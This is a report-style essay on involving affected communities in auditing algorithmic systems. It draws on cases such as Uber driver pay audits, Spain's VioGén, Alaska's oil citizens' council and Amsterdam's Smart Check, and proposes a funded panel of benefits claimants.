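People affected by a system often know which ways of collecting data are dangerous. The Colorado researchers first proposed that drivers put a code in their cars that passengers could scan to enter what they had paid. Drivers pointed out that a passenger might complain and Uber might then close the driver's account. The researchers dropped the idea and used Argyle instead, a commercial service that retrieves a worker's records from Uber once the worker logs in. Two members of the team checked its accuracy by taking rides together, one as driver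 and the other as passenger.

Over about 18 months, 45 drivers contributed records of 76,625 trips. Uber's average take rate was 30 per cent. In a survey, participating drivers had guessed that it was 55 per cent and thought 21 per cent would be fair. The actual figure for the participants was 33 per cent. The audit therefore supported the drivers' complaint but showed that they had overestimated Uber's take rate. The 30 per cent figure is probably a little high, because Calacci and colleagues left out trips on which Uber lost money.

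Data protection law in Britain entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used this right to audit Uber's pay to drivers there, working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Over two years, two of the Oxford researchers regularly spent days in its office and attended union meetings and protests. Worker Info Exchange requested the data for drivers who had authorised it to, and 258 of them volunteered records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

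Uber's replies typically came as 40 to 45 disorganised files per driver. The researchers wrote software to clean the files, and it ran on a single laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office. They received only records without names or contact details and could not link them back to individuals, though Worker Info Exchange or the driver could. The drivers' organisation also helped set the questions and decided how to campaign with the results, so the project comes close to a community-led audit.

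In 2023 Uber had introduced dynamic pricing in Britain, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Uber said its cut had remained stable. Binns and colleagues found that the mean take rate had indeed stayed at 25 per cent, but the median had risen to 29 per cent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, which lets a company earn more without changing its average take rate. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40:

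25 per cent of both fares: £2.50 + £10 = £12.50

10 per cent of the £10 fare and 40 per cent of the £40 fare: £1 + £16 = £17

The two take rates average 25 per cent in both cases. In the drivers' records, the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after the change. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before dynamic pricing and the year after, 93 earned less per hour.

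Communities sometimes hold data that nobody else has. In January 2025 Eticas was studying whether ride-hailing apps offered worse prices or service around Roma settlements in Spain. Official records do not show where many of these settlements are, partly because residents distrust government censuses. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma people for years, supplied its own list of locations. Someone could use such a list to target the residents, so the organisation has good reason to control who sees it.

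### Judging what counts as harm

People who have the same records can still disagree about what to count. Binns and colleagues showed 15 drivers a graph of hourly pay under two definitions of working time. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, in a ruling that the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted time spent logged in and waiting. Drivers called the line based on the tribunal's definition "the real line". Between 2020 and 2024, average pay before fuel, insurance and maintenance was £29.46 an hour under Uber's definition and £15.98 under the tribunal's. An auditor who accepted Uber's definition could therefore have reported nearly twice the hourly pay found under the tribunal's definition without making an arithmetic error.

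Judging harm can also require cultural knowledge. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian culture and language. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four one-hour workshops that researchers and a local education organisation held in March 2025 with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on the island of O'ahu. The teachers, 15 of whom already used AI in their work, discussed problems with generative AI and sketched tools for auditing it.

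One teacher had noticed a chatbot mixing up two traditional stories about Maui that pupils have to learn separately. Others objected to an AI-written maths problem that would have passed a test of arithmetic but was about picking pineapples, a crop they associated with the islands' colonisation. The teachers also found that AI gave shallow or Western accounts of Hawai'i, ignored its ethnic diversity and made its culture look like something from the past.

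The teachers sketched tools that reflected local ideas about evidence. Hawaiian stories and proverbs have several legitimate interpretations, so some teachers wanted to trace a source's genealogy, meaning who wrote it and who taught the author. An ordinary fact-checker, which looks for one correct answer, would not help much with this.

But the teachers did not all agree. Some saw no bias in the pineapple problem. Others had never heard of the traditional bamboo stamp that an AI system had drawn wrongly, so they could not have spotted the error. Participants in one workshop favoured oversight of an auditing tool by state education officials, those in another wanted to keep government out, and those in a third were interested in letting each school decide. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more responsibility to people with deeper cultural knowledge and recording disagreements instead of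 averaging them out. Both suggestions seem right, though the first still requires someone to decide who has that knowledge.

The project produced a design but no working tool. Its clearest effect was that the researchers dropped their plan to build a general-purpose auditing tool for Hawai'i's teachers, because it might oversimplify the local knowledge it was meant to protect. The project's twenty-two volunteers could reveal kinds of error but not how common those errors were.

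A majority vote may be a poor way to settle such disagreements. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a website where users look for and report harmful results from an image generator. Over three weeks, 45 students at a US university submitted 164 reports about the model Stable Diffusion. One student saw nothing wrong with its pictures of Pakistani people until comparing them with its pictures of Indian people, which were much higher in quality.

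The researchers then asked 84 paid online workers whether they could understand why each reporter saw harm. On average, about 80 per cent could. In a few cases, though, the whole research team understood the report but most of the workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reporters came from minorities with few members among the workers. A company that discarded reports most workers did not understand might therefore lose the ones its own staff were least likely to think of.

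### Drafting and publishing

Before publication, affected people can correct misreadings and point out details that would identify someone. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend explaining the technical analysis so that partners can take part in it, and sharing code and data where this is safe. To protect participants, they also recommend replacing exact figures with ranges and leaving out the highest and lowest values. A claimants' group could check a draft about the benefits tool for identifying details, since a case study of three families at one address might identify them to their neighbours.

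It is harder to decide how much control a community should have over the findings themselves. From October 2023, the Colorado researchers gave the union slides with charts and plain explanations. Organisers found extreme cases useful, such as trips on which Uber kept 80 per cent or more, but had less use for averages, which hid those cases. When the figures did not support their arguments, they looked for other data.

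A union represents its members and may choose the examples that best support them, but an auditor also has to report findings that weaken their case, such as that drivers had overestimated Uber's share. Claimants could likewise decide how to use an audit of the benefits tool in a campaign, but not which findings the audit leaves out. This rule limits one way that involving affected communities might bias an audit.

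### Following up

In June 2024, after the Colorado audit, the state's governor signed SB 24-75, which requires ride-hailing companies to show both driver and passenger what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The requirement took effect in February 2025. Two union organisers told the researchers that the data had prepared them for negotiations and influenced the wording of the bill.

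This evidence is encouraging but weak. Calacci and colleagues could not trace any phrase in the law to their data. One of them worked part-time for the union, and they acknowledge that the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise researchers they hoped to keep working with. The law also did not set a minimum pay or limit the take rate. The audit probably helped drivers see how a fare is divided, but nobody has shown that it raised their pay.

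In Britain, Worker Info Exchange has used the Uber findings in its organising and in a call for city governments to improve public data on ride-hailing. Binns and colleagues record no resulting change in Uber's pricing.

Eticas had even less leverage over the Spanish government. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the foundation repeatedly offered the responsible ministry a free and confidential internal audit from 2018 onwards. Officials welcomed the idea but did not act on it. In 2021, Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence (Eticas, 2024).

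The audit found that police kept the automatic risk score in 95 per cent of cases, although they are allowed to change it. Of the women interviewed, 80 per cent reported problems with VioGén and only 35 per cent knew their own score. Reading the software's code would not have revealed the last two figures. But Eticas had no access to the system and had to infer how it worked. Its interviews also cannot show how often the score is wrong across all the women in the system.

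Years later, outsiders still could not test the algorithm directly. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted newspaper investigation, reported that the government had refused to make the algorithm available for an outside audit and that the victims interviewed rarely knew it had played a part in their cases. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also reported that no independent audit had taken place, presumably not counting work done without access to the algorithm. One death cannot establish an error rate, but it shows how serious the harm from a wrong score may be.

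User-reported testing leaves the follow-up to the company. Deng and colleagues showed the students' reports to ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry. All of them found the reports useful, but they were only imagining how they might use them at work, and none had committed to fixing anything. Several said reports that surprised other users could help a team set priorities, and one explained that these were the problems likely to attract attention on social media.

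A company that followed this advice would deal last with harms that surprised nobody. For example, users may expect an image generator to draw disabled people badly, but the pictures still do damage. Deng and colleagues recognise that systems like theirs "firmly place the choice to take action with practitioners" and suggest that users may also need ways to organise independently. Professional auditors face a similar problem. In the 2022 survey, 80 per cent had recommended changes that nobody carried out, and 65 per cent lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time.

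### How far the evidence can be trusted

These cases give good reason to think that affected people notice harms that experts would miss. The drivers' definition of working time and the confused Maui stories are convincing examples because an outsider can check them once they are pointed out. The size of the advantage is unknown, since none of the studies had community members and experts audit the same system separately. The WeAudit students mostly showed that they noticed more when they compared pictures than they had at first. They also had blind spots. Of the tags they used to say whom a picture harmed, 69 per cent concerned race or gender, and nobody linked disability with education.

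Estimates of how common a harm is need more caution, because people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer. Suppose a claimants' group asks people flagged by the benefits tool to share their files. If 30 per cent of the 450 honest people respond, but only 10 per cent of the 150 who committed fraud, the group receives:

Honest: 0.3 × 450 = 135

Fraudulent: 0.1 × 150 = 15

Share honest: 135 / 150 = 90 per cent

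The true share is 75 per cent. More responses would not correct the error if the two groups kept responding at such different rates.

The same problem affects the Uber study. If its 114 long-serving drivers had been a random sample, the share of such drivers who earned less after dynamic pricing would probably lie between about 74 and 89 per cent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the drivers had all signed up with an organisation that helps workers in dispute with platforms, so they may not be typical of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. Binns and colleagues found that their participants resembled other drivers in sex and were somewhat younger. This is only partly reassuring, because drivers of the same age can differ in how well they are doing. The researchers also could not tell how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing, because passenger demand and the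 number of drivers had changed too.

Companies can also weaken outside evidence without refusing access. In February 2022, Uber stopped showing what passengers had paid in the files it sent to drivers, which left a one-year gap in the data on take rates. The Colorado audit covered only Uber because the records Argyle obtained from Lyft did not include passengers' fares.

Participants take on work and risks that can easily go unseen in a published audit. The WeAudit students tried about five sets of prompts for each report they submitted, so a company that paid per report would not pay for most of their work. Deng and colleagues tested the site on students partly to avoid burdening marginalised groups at an early stage, so they cannot say how well it would work for those groups. In Colorado, some drivers remained wary of signing up. A court could order the researchers or Argyle to reveal who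 had taken part, and drivers had to trust Argyle not to resell their data. A benefits claimant has even more to fear, because the agency that might resent her participation also decides whether she receives benefits.

### What a well-resourced auditing body could repair

An auditing body with money, permanent staff and legal access could correct several of these weaknesses:

| Weakness | What the body could do | What would remain |
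|---|---|---|
| Volunteers differ from other people | Draw a random sample from the agency's records and compare volunteers with it | Some people in the sample will refuse to talk or be impossible to find |
| Participants do unpaid work | Pay for all their time, including searches that find nothing, and clean the data for them | Payments may affect a claimant's benefits unless the law exempts them |
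| Participants risk retaliation | Keep their names apart from their records and pay for legal help | A court may still order disclosure |
| The company controls the records | Obtain complete records under a law or contract and check them against participants' own papers | The company may never have recorded what matters |

Better access to records would also help auditors investigate why pay changed. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and extended it to the rest of the UK by the summer. An auditing body with every driver's records could have compared changes in pay in London with changes in cities that did not yet have dynamic pricing. If pay had fallen equally in both, dynamic pricing would be a less likely cause. The 258 volunteers worked mostly in London, so their records allowed only a limited comparison.

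The body should still leave some work to community organisations. Drivers gave their records to Worker Info Exchange because it was already helping them, and it spent years pressing platforms to answer requests, often with complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. An auditing body that hired its own recruiters might get fewer replies, even with a better budget. It would probably do better to pay a community organisation for its work and let it keep control of the link between names and records. Without long-term funding, such a partnership may end when the research grant runs out.

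Eticas had offered to audit VioGén for free and still did not get access to the system, so money alone would not have secured it. Eticas needed a law requiring the ministry to open the system to an auditor, and a regulator or court that could order changes if the women's complaints proved justified.

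## Channels between auditing bodies and communities that last

An auditing body with a legal right to an agency's records still has to learn, year after year, what is going wrong for the people those records describe. Partnerships between technical experts and community groups often end too soon to keep auditors informed.

### Why relations lapse

For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim and colleagues interviewed five AI researchers about their work with non-profits and community groups. The evidence is thin because all five came from the interviewers' own networks, they mostly described building AI tools rather than auditing them, and no community members took part. But the reasons the researchers gave for failed partnerships would apply to audits too.

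Much of the difficulty was financial. One researcher said work with community organisations was harder to fund than defence work, and another said there was little funding to maintain a system once it was built. Community organisations also need money to pay participants for their time and to pay the staff who coordinate them.

Three of the five researchers said their non-profit partners no longer used the tools the researchers had built. In some cases the project had ended and the researchers had moved to other universities. In others the non-profit had changed how it collected data, which made the tool useless. One collaboration broke down just before launch, although the non-profit's chief executive had been enthusiastic at the start. The researcher later thought the partner should have attended far more of the meetings, including the technical ones.

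Academic careers reward technical publications, and time spent with a tenants' group or a food bank produces few of them. One interviewee suggested that researchers who wanted to do some good might do it more efficiently by writing open-source software, without recruiting anyone. Another left out a relevant group because the extra approvals could have added years to the study. Community groups have told researchers that it is unacceptable to arrive, produce research and leave.

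Senior researchers kept up contact with many organisations and used it to find suitable projects for students. One network held regular events until groups began to approach the researchers unprompted. Both arrangements lasted longer than any single project, though the first still depends on the senior researchers staying.

### Five properties of a standing channel

A standing channel is a lasting, funded way for a community and an auditing body to exchange information and demands, independent of any single audit. The failures above suggest that it needs five properties.

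Communities must be able to start contact with an auditing body. In the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues reviewed, researchers did most of the recruiting, so contact usually began when it suited the researchers. A benefits claimant whose payment stops needs to be able to tell the auditing body when it happens.

The auditing body must reply to community members by a deadline, because people who give up their evenings and hear nothing back will reasonably stop coming. It may refuse their requests, as long as it gives reasons.

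Funding must be secure for several years and cover the community's costs as well as the auditor's. Claimants also need information and technical help, because a group that cannot read an error table has to rely on the auditor's interpretation. The channel must also survive changes of staff on both sides, so somebody has to write down what each side asked for and promised.

A duty to consult "as appropriate", like the one in California's SB 813, guarantees none of the five. Several institutions outside AI have had decades to try them.

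### The oil council in Alaska

Alyeska, the company that runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez, once rejected a proposal for a citizens' group to advise it on the environment. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. According to Steiner (1994), Alyeska's owners then replaced its management, and the new managers set up the group, which became the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC).

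The council's legal basis is a contract it signed with Alyeska in February 1990 and the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed that August after finding that many people blamed the spill partly on complacency in industry and government. The relevant part of the act is now in Title 33 of the U.S. Code.

Under the Act's standard scheme, if an association of industry and government representatives rejects a council's advice, it must give written reasons within five days. The oil companies must also fund the council, because official approval of their oil-spill plans is valid only while they do. This condition is a much firmer guarantee than a promise of support, since a company without an approved plan has a serious problem.

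Prince William Sound uses an alternative that the Act also allows, so the five-day rule does not apply there. The standard requirements count as met if Alyeska funds a citizens' group by contract for as long as the pipeline operates, and if the President certifies every year that the group is broadly representative and serves the Act's purposes. The Coast Guard now reviews the council's applications. If Alyeska stopped paying, the standard scheme would apply again, so the company could not escape citizen oversight by breaking the contract.

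Nineteen organisations belong to the council, including towns, fishing and aquaculture groups, Alaska Native organisations, and environmental, recreation and tourism groups. Each appoints its own director, who serves a two-year term and answers to that organisation. Government agencies have seats but no votes. According to PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025), Alyeska paid about $4.27 million in the 2025 financial year. The payment began at $2 million, but US prices are now about two and a half times their 1990 level, so it has probably lost some value to inflation.

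PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* guarantees the council access to the company's facilities and denies Alyeska "any degree of control" over the council. Alyeska still has some influence, because the two renegotiate the council's funding every three years and the company can audit how the council spends it. After one such audit, a 2010 settlement required the council to check its own compliance with the contract every year (PWSRCAC, 2024). This yearly check is reasonable bookkeeping, but it also gives the company a way to question work it dislikes.

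The money lets the council hire engineers, chemists and lawyers, whose expertise a volunteer group could not supply. The council has tested mussels, sediment and water for oil since 1993. When current and former Alyeska employees came to it with safety concerns, it commissioned a review, which in 2023 reported unacceptable risks at the terminal. The council also wrote to Congress that April, warning that regulators no longer coordinated their oversight properly.

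Two senators then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate. GAO's *Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (2025) confirmed that the regulators' joint office had cut back its shared monitoring and public reports since 2005, and recommended that the agencies clarify who was responsible for what. A local group had used its own experts to get the regulators examined. A claimants' group could hardly do the same with only volunteers.

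Progress on repairs has been slower. Protective liners around the terminal's 14 crude oil storage tanks are supposed to keep leaks out of the groundwater. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in them, and in 2019 the council urged the state regulator to make sure they would work. The council then paid for research into ways of testing liners that lie under several feet of gravel. In February 2025 the regulator gave Alyeska until November 2028 to finish its inspections. Six months later Alyeska changed its proposed test method, and the council had to start its review again. If the inspections run to the deadline, they will end nine years after the council's recommendation, and any necessary repairs would come after that.

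The council also cannot always get the documents it requests. By November 2025 it still had not received the investigation report on an August 2023 fire near one of the storage tanks, though it had asked both Alyeska and the state fire marshal.

Most of this comes from the council's application to keep its certification, in which the council has every reason to present its work well. GAO's *Oil Spill Prevention* (1993), an early outside evaluation, found that Alaska's two councils had greatly increased public involvement and managed their money adequately. But it also found considerable mistrust between the councils and industry, with disputes over the design of studies, the release of results and how far the councils should campaign for change. Nobody has shown how many spills the council prevented, and that would be hard to do without a similar port that had no council for comparison.

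Congress hoped in 1990 that other major US oil terminals would eventually get similar programmes. Lewis, in *Washington Watch*, hopes that Congress will reconsider a council for the Gulf Coast if another major spill happens there.

### France's nuclear commissions

France has local information commissions (CLIs, from the French name) for its nuclear sites. They began with a 1981 government circular, but few officials applied it, the head of the commissions' national association told a parliamentary inquiry, in a record published by the Assemblée nationale. A 2006 law gave the commissions a firmer legal basis. Local elected officials make up at least half of each commission, alongside environmental groups, trade unions and people with relevant expertise. The commissions monitor safety at their sites, inform residents and may order their own studies.

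In a joint statement marking the law's twentieth anniversary, the commissions' association ANCCLI (2026) and its partners say that the nuclear regulator investigates and decides, a national committee debates, and the commissions question and keep watch locally. The signatories credit this division of labour with making French nuclear safety more robust, but they are judging a system they are part of.

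The commissions have never had enough money to do the job properly. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, their association said that each needed €150,000 a year and had €20,000 on average, according to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale. By December 2025 there were 35 commissions. Another question in the Assemblée nationale put their combined budget, with the association's, at €1.3 million:

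€1.3 million / 35 = about €37,000 each, even if the association took nothing

That is a quarter of what the association says they need. The Collectivité européenne d'Alsace recorded that the commission overseeing one plant in Alsace was due to receive €28,000 from the regulator for its work in 2025. One study by an outside engineer could use up most of that.

The 2006 law was supposed to prevent this by letting commissions with their own legal personality receive part of a tax on nuclear installations. The tax brought in about €500 million a year when a deputy raised the matter in the Assemblée nationale, but no budget law had by then made the transfer possible. In another Assemblée exchange, the government replied that the state and local authorities shared the cost of the commissions. France has kept its channel open for decades, with a permanent legal basis, but commissions that cannot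 pay for studies gain little from the right to order them. Alaska's single council has about three times as much money as all the French commissions together.

### Farmworkers and a complaint line

The Fair Food Program began in Florida's tomato fields, where federal prosecutors had brought a series of forced-labour cases. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, persuaded restaurant and supermarket chains to sign binding agreements. The buyers pay a small premium towards workers' wages and stop buying from growers who break the programme's code of conduct.

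Investigators from the Fair Food Standards Council, the programme's monitoring organisation, answer a complaint line that workers can call at any hour. The council also audits the farms, so its auditors know what workers have been reporting before they visit. Farmworkers also teach new workers their rights during paid working time. This teaching matters for AI because a complaint line for benefits claimants would get few calls if nobody told them about the scoring tool.

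A grower who ignores a finding can lose important customers, which gives complaints a force that the councils in Alaska and France lack. But the programme's reach depends on those customers. The hamburger chain Wendy's refused to join for years, and growers could sell to it and other non-members regardless of what the auditors found. The monitoring organisation has also relied heavily on charitable grants. Reports of better conditions are plausible and widespread, but they draw largely on the programme's own records and interviews and do not compare its farms with similar farms outside it.

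### Petitions to the World Bank

The World Bank's Inspection Panel takes complaints from people who believe a Bank-financed project has harmed or will harm them because the Bank broke its own policies. The Bank's board created the panel by resolution in 1993. Any two or more affected people can file a request, and the Bank's management then has 21 working days to respond. The panel decides whether to recommend an investigation. If an investigation finds fault, management has six weeks to propose a response.

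The World Bank's Inspection Panel has three members, who each serve a single five-year term and may never work for the Bank afterwards. The Bank funds the panel, but it cannot reward a member for a lenient report with a later job. The panel hires its own experts, while the people who file requests get no adviser of their own and often depend on campaign groups for help.

The World Bank Inspection Panel's first case concerned Arun III, a large dam planned in Nepal. The Bank withdrew from the project in 1995, after the panel's investigation. The panel was less effective elsewhere in its early years because the Bank's board had to authorise each investigation and turned some down, which weakened communities' right to start one. In 1999 the board agreed to approve the panel's recommendations without judging the merits of a request.

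The panel still cannot halt a project or award compensation. In 2020 the board added a service that lets communities and borrowing governments negotiate a remedy, implicitly admitting that a finding of fault had often not been enough.

| Property | Alaska's council | French commissions | Fair Food Program | World Bank panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the community start it? | Yes, the council chooses its own projects | Yes, if the commission can afford the work | Yes, by calling | Yes, two people are enough |
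| Must someone reply by a deadline? | Not under the contract route | Nobody has to follow the advice | Growers must correct violations or lose buyers | Yes, at two stages |
| Is funding secure? | Yes, though the sum is renegotiated | No | Partly | Yes, from the Bank |
| Does the community get technical help? | Yes, from experts it hires | Rarely | Yes, from investigators and other workers | Only indirectly |
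| Does it survive changes of staff? | Yes, since 1990 | Yes, under the 2006 law | So far | Yes, since 1993 |

### Amsterdam's Participation Council

Amsterdam already had a standing body for welfare claimants when it decided to build Smart Check, an AI tool much like the one in the benefits example. Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in a joint 2025 investigation.

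City officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory group that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members opposed the plan because they worried about discrimination, with good reason after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and objected to the city treating people who needed help as suspects. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead with the project.

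The city took the risk of bias seriously. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, and the developers reweighted the training data to reduce the difference. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it later that year.

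The pilot's results, rather than the council's objections, seem to have ended Smart Check. The council still had value, because it warned of discrimination before the city had committed most of its money and effort. But its members had no right to demand particular tests or veto the pilot. Their main objection was that the tool treated applicants as suspects, which no test of bias could answer because it would have been true even of a perfectly even-handed tool. A standing channel therefore has to let a community question whether a system should exist, and oblige someone to answer that question separately from the error rates.

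### Monitoring by users

Councils meet only a few times a year, but an AI system can change overnight. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that could let a community record problems as they happen. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user describes what she was trying to do, how it went and how satisfied she was, and supplies a link to the conversation. The system stores her description with the transcript. She can review or delete her reports at any time and does not need to create an account.

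In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 were usable. The average satisfaction score was 4.19 out of 5, yet the students failed to get what they wanted in 45 conversations, or 23 per cent. One student rated a long conversation 4 although about a tenth of what the model said was wrong, which a company that looked only at the ratings would have missed.

Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues think long conversations often indicate difficulty rather than engagement. Harder tasks may need more questions and fail more often, so the length itself is probably not the cause. The students chose which conversations to report, so these rates do not describe their use of ChatGPT as a whole.

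The trial showed that people can collect this evidence, but two weeks is too short to show whether they would keep doing it. The students were offered a chance to win one of six $50 gift cards. Researchers recruited them and classified the failures, and no company had to respond to them. The tool also depends on ChatGPT's conversation-sharing feature, so it could stop working if OpenAI changed that feature. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that lasting use would require clear ownership of the data and a community with its own evaluation questions and the standing to act on its records.

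A version for benefits claimants would need more than a new form, because claimants have no conversation with the scoring tool to share. They could instead record the date their payments stopped, photograph the agency's letter and note when the money came back. Fifty such records in a month might reveal a faulty software update long before the yearly audit did. An auditor would still have to check the pattern against the agency's files, because the records would not show how many claimants had no trouble.

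### A panel for benefits claimants

A city could combine the useful parts of these examples by attaching a panel of claimants to the body that audits its benefits tool. The figures below are invented, and the law would have to grant several of the powers.

The panel has 12 members who serve three-year terms, and four places change each year. The auditing body draws six members at random from people the tool has flagged, including those who gave up their claims, and four from other claimants. Claimants' organisations choose the remaining two. The panel combines these methods because every way of choosing representatives leaves someone out. Members keep their places if they stop claiming, since many people claim for only a few months.

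Members receive $30 an hour for about 80 hours a year, and the law exempts the payment from benefit calculations. The panel also has a half-time technical adviser and a half-time coordinator:

Members: 12 × 80 × $30 = $28,800

Adviser: $60,000

Coordinator: $35,000

Interpreters, childcare and travel: $16,200

One audit at the panel's request: $110,000

Total: $250,000 a year

That is about 6 per cent of what Alyeska pays for its council, but it still comes to $25 for each of the city's 10,000 claims. Smaller cities that use the same tool would do better to share an adviser, and perhaps a panel.

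The funding runs for six years and rises with prices. The agency may use the tool only while the panel is funded, a condition modeled on the rule for Alaskan oil-spill plans. An official who wanted to cut off the panel's funding would therefore have to stop using the tool too. This condition is the part of the design most worth copying, because the French experience suggests that a general legal duty to pay may not be enough.

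Once a year, the 12 members can trigger an audit with eight votes, without proving anything first. They choose the question, such as what happens to people who stop answering letters. The auditor chooses the method and reports everything she finds, including results that weaken the claimants' case.

The panel can trigger a further audit if a quick check supports one. The adviser draws 40 closed cases at random from the people the tool flagged and counts how many the agency cleared. If the agency cleared more than 20, the audit goes ahead. With three in four flagged people honest, as in this example, the check would almost always lead to an audit. If the tool improved until only 40 per cent were honest, chance would still trigger an audit about 7 per cent of the time, which seems tolerable. The check would miss people whom the agency had wrongly recorded as fraudulent, so the adviser should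 report abandoned claims separately.

The panel hires the adviser and can dismiss her. She sees case files in the auditing body's secure room but tells members only about patterns, since they might recognise a neighbour in a file. Without her, the panel would face the same difficulty as Amsterdam's council, whose members had to respond to a technical plan the city had drawn up.

The auditing body must answer each request in writing within 30 days, by accepting it, narrowing it or refusing it with reasons. If it misses the deadline, the request counts as accepted. After an audit, the agency has 60 days to say what it will change and by when. The completion date matters because an issue can stay open for a long time while everyone keeps replying, as the dispute over Alaska's tank liners shows. Both answers go into a public log, where new members and auditors can also see what their predecessors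 promised.

Because members depend on the agency they criticise, an official outside it should review any decision to cut a member's benefits during her term.

| Part of the design | Precedent outside AI | Experience in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A standing panel that includes claimants | Alaska's council, for people affected by oil | Amsterdam's Participation Council |
| Fixed terms with pay | Fixed terms in Alaska, where volunteers do much of the work | Payment for single studies, but not for years of service |
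| A right to trigger an audit | Petitions to the World Bank panel, though its board authorises investigations | Untested |
| Its own technical adviser | Experts whom Alaska's council hires | Researchers who helped drivers' organisations with particular audits |
| A written answer by a deadline | Management's replies at the World Bank, and the five-day rule in US law | Untested |
| Permission to use the tool that depends on funding | US law on Alaskan oil-spill plans | Untested |

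Nobody has tried the whole combination in any field. A legislature might reasonably test it in a few cities first and compare them with other cities that use the same tool, measuring how long payments stay wrongly stopped as well as how many audits take place. The duty to reply in writing could start sooner, since an auditing body can adopt it voluntarily at little cost.

Letting claimants trigger an audit is likely to cause the most trouble. Some of the audits they request will find nothing wrong, and the city will complain about the expense. When an audit does find something, the vendor will probably argue that the auditing body had decided the outcome in advance, because it takes requests from claimants and pays them.

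## Impartiality and who oversees the auditing body

A vendor that accuses an auditing body of serving claimants has a serious argument. A credible auditor has no stake in the result of an audit, but affected communities do, so a body that answers to them shares their bias and deserves no more trust than a firm that answers to the vendor. If this is right, a city should not give claimants any say in its audits.

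### Having a stake in the result

Almost all auditors have some stake. They may want another contract, a reputation for exposing scandals, or lower taxes. Being an outsider does not guarantee impartiality. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) chose third-party assessors because they expected fewer conflicts of interest. But they define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, which could include the vendor's own staff from another department.

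Kalkar and colleagues set a more realistic standard, under which an evaluator may hold values and opinions about AI as long as these do not determine the finding in advance. They point out that forensic laboratories had to adopt safeguards against bias because expertise and good intentions did not prevent it.

Financial auditing exists largely to protect investors, who have a great deal at stake, and people don't dismiss an audit because investors wanted it. Claimants are in a slightly different position, because someone deciding whether to buy shares needs accurate figures, good or bad, whereas a group campaigning against the benefits tool would rather hear that 75 per cent of the people it flagged were honest than that 30 per cent were. The auditor should therefore not depend on anyone who wants a particular answer.

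Affected communities have a stake in an audit's result, but their members don't all want the same one. An honest claimant under investigation benefits if the audit finds many wrong flags. Another claimant, whose payments have never stopped, may want the agency to catch more fraud because fraud makes voters resent everyone who claims.

The argument wrongly assumes that an auditing body that answers to a community will share its bias. An auditing body is accountable to claimants if it has to explain its work to them and faces consequences for doing it badly. Claimants control the body if they can decide what it reports or punish it for an unwelcome result. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the body would face the same consequence if equally careful work had produced the opposite finding. Losing a contract for ignoring the panel's letters is accountability, because the body would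 have lost it whatever it found, while losing it for reporting that only 30 per cent of flagged people were honest is control.

A panel that could dismiss the auditor would have some control over her even if it never did, because she would know that it could. The power to remove her should therefore belong to an overseer that has no stake in the audit's result. Claimants can have a good deal of influence without that power. In Colorado, the drivers' union helped choose the question, and the researchers still reported that drivers had overestimated Uber's share of the fare.

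### Influence over the question

Companies already help choose the question an audit answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and is one of Kalkar's co-authors, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she works with the client to define what "good" means in every engagement, because the field has no clear standards. The vendor may object to claimants choosing even the question, because that choice also affects what the public learns. But if a client can help define success without discrediting the audit, claimants can suggest what to count.

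The danger comes when someone chooses the question after seeing the answers. Suppose the benefits tool treats every group alike, and the auditor compares wrong flags across 20 groups of claimants, using a test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64 per cent

A claimants' group could publicise one of 20 results and leave out the other 19, and a vendor could try 20 measures of accuracy and advertise only the best. Recording the plan before testing makes both kinds of selective reporting detectable. Kalkar and colleagues also recommend that the report separate planned tests from anything the auditor found by exploring further.

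Fixing an audit plan in advance can delay the confirmation of unexpected findings. For example, an auditor may notice only halfway through that most of the wrongly flagged claims come from people in shared housing. She can report this as an exploratory finding, but confirming it on new claims could take another year. A vendor might also use the plan as an excuse to refuse any record not listed in it.

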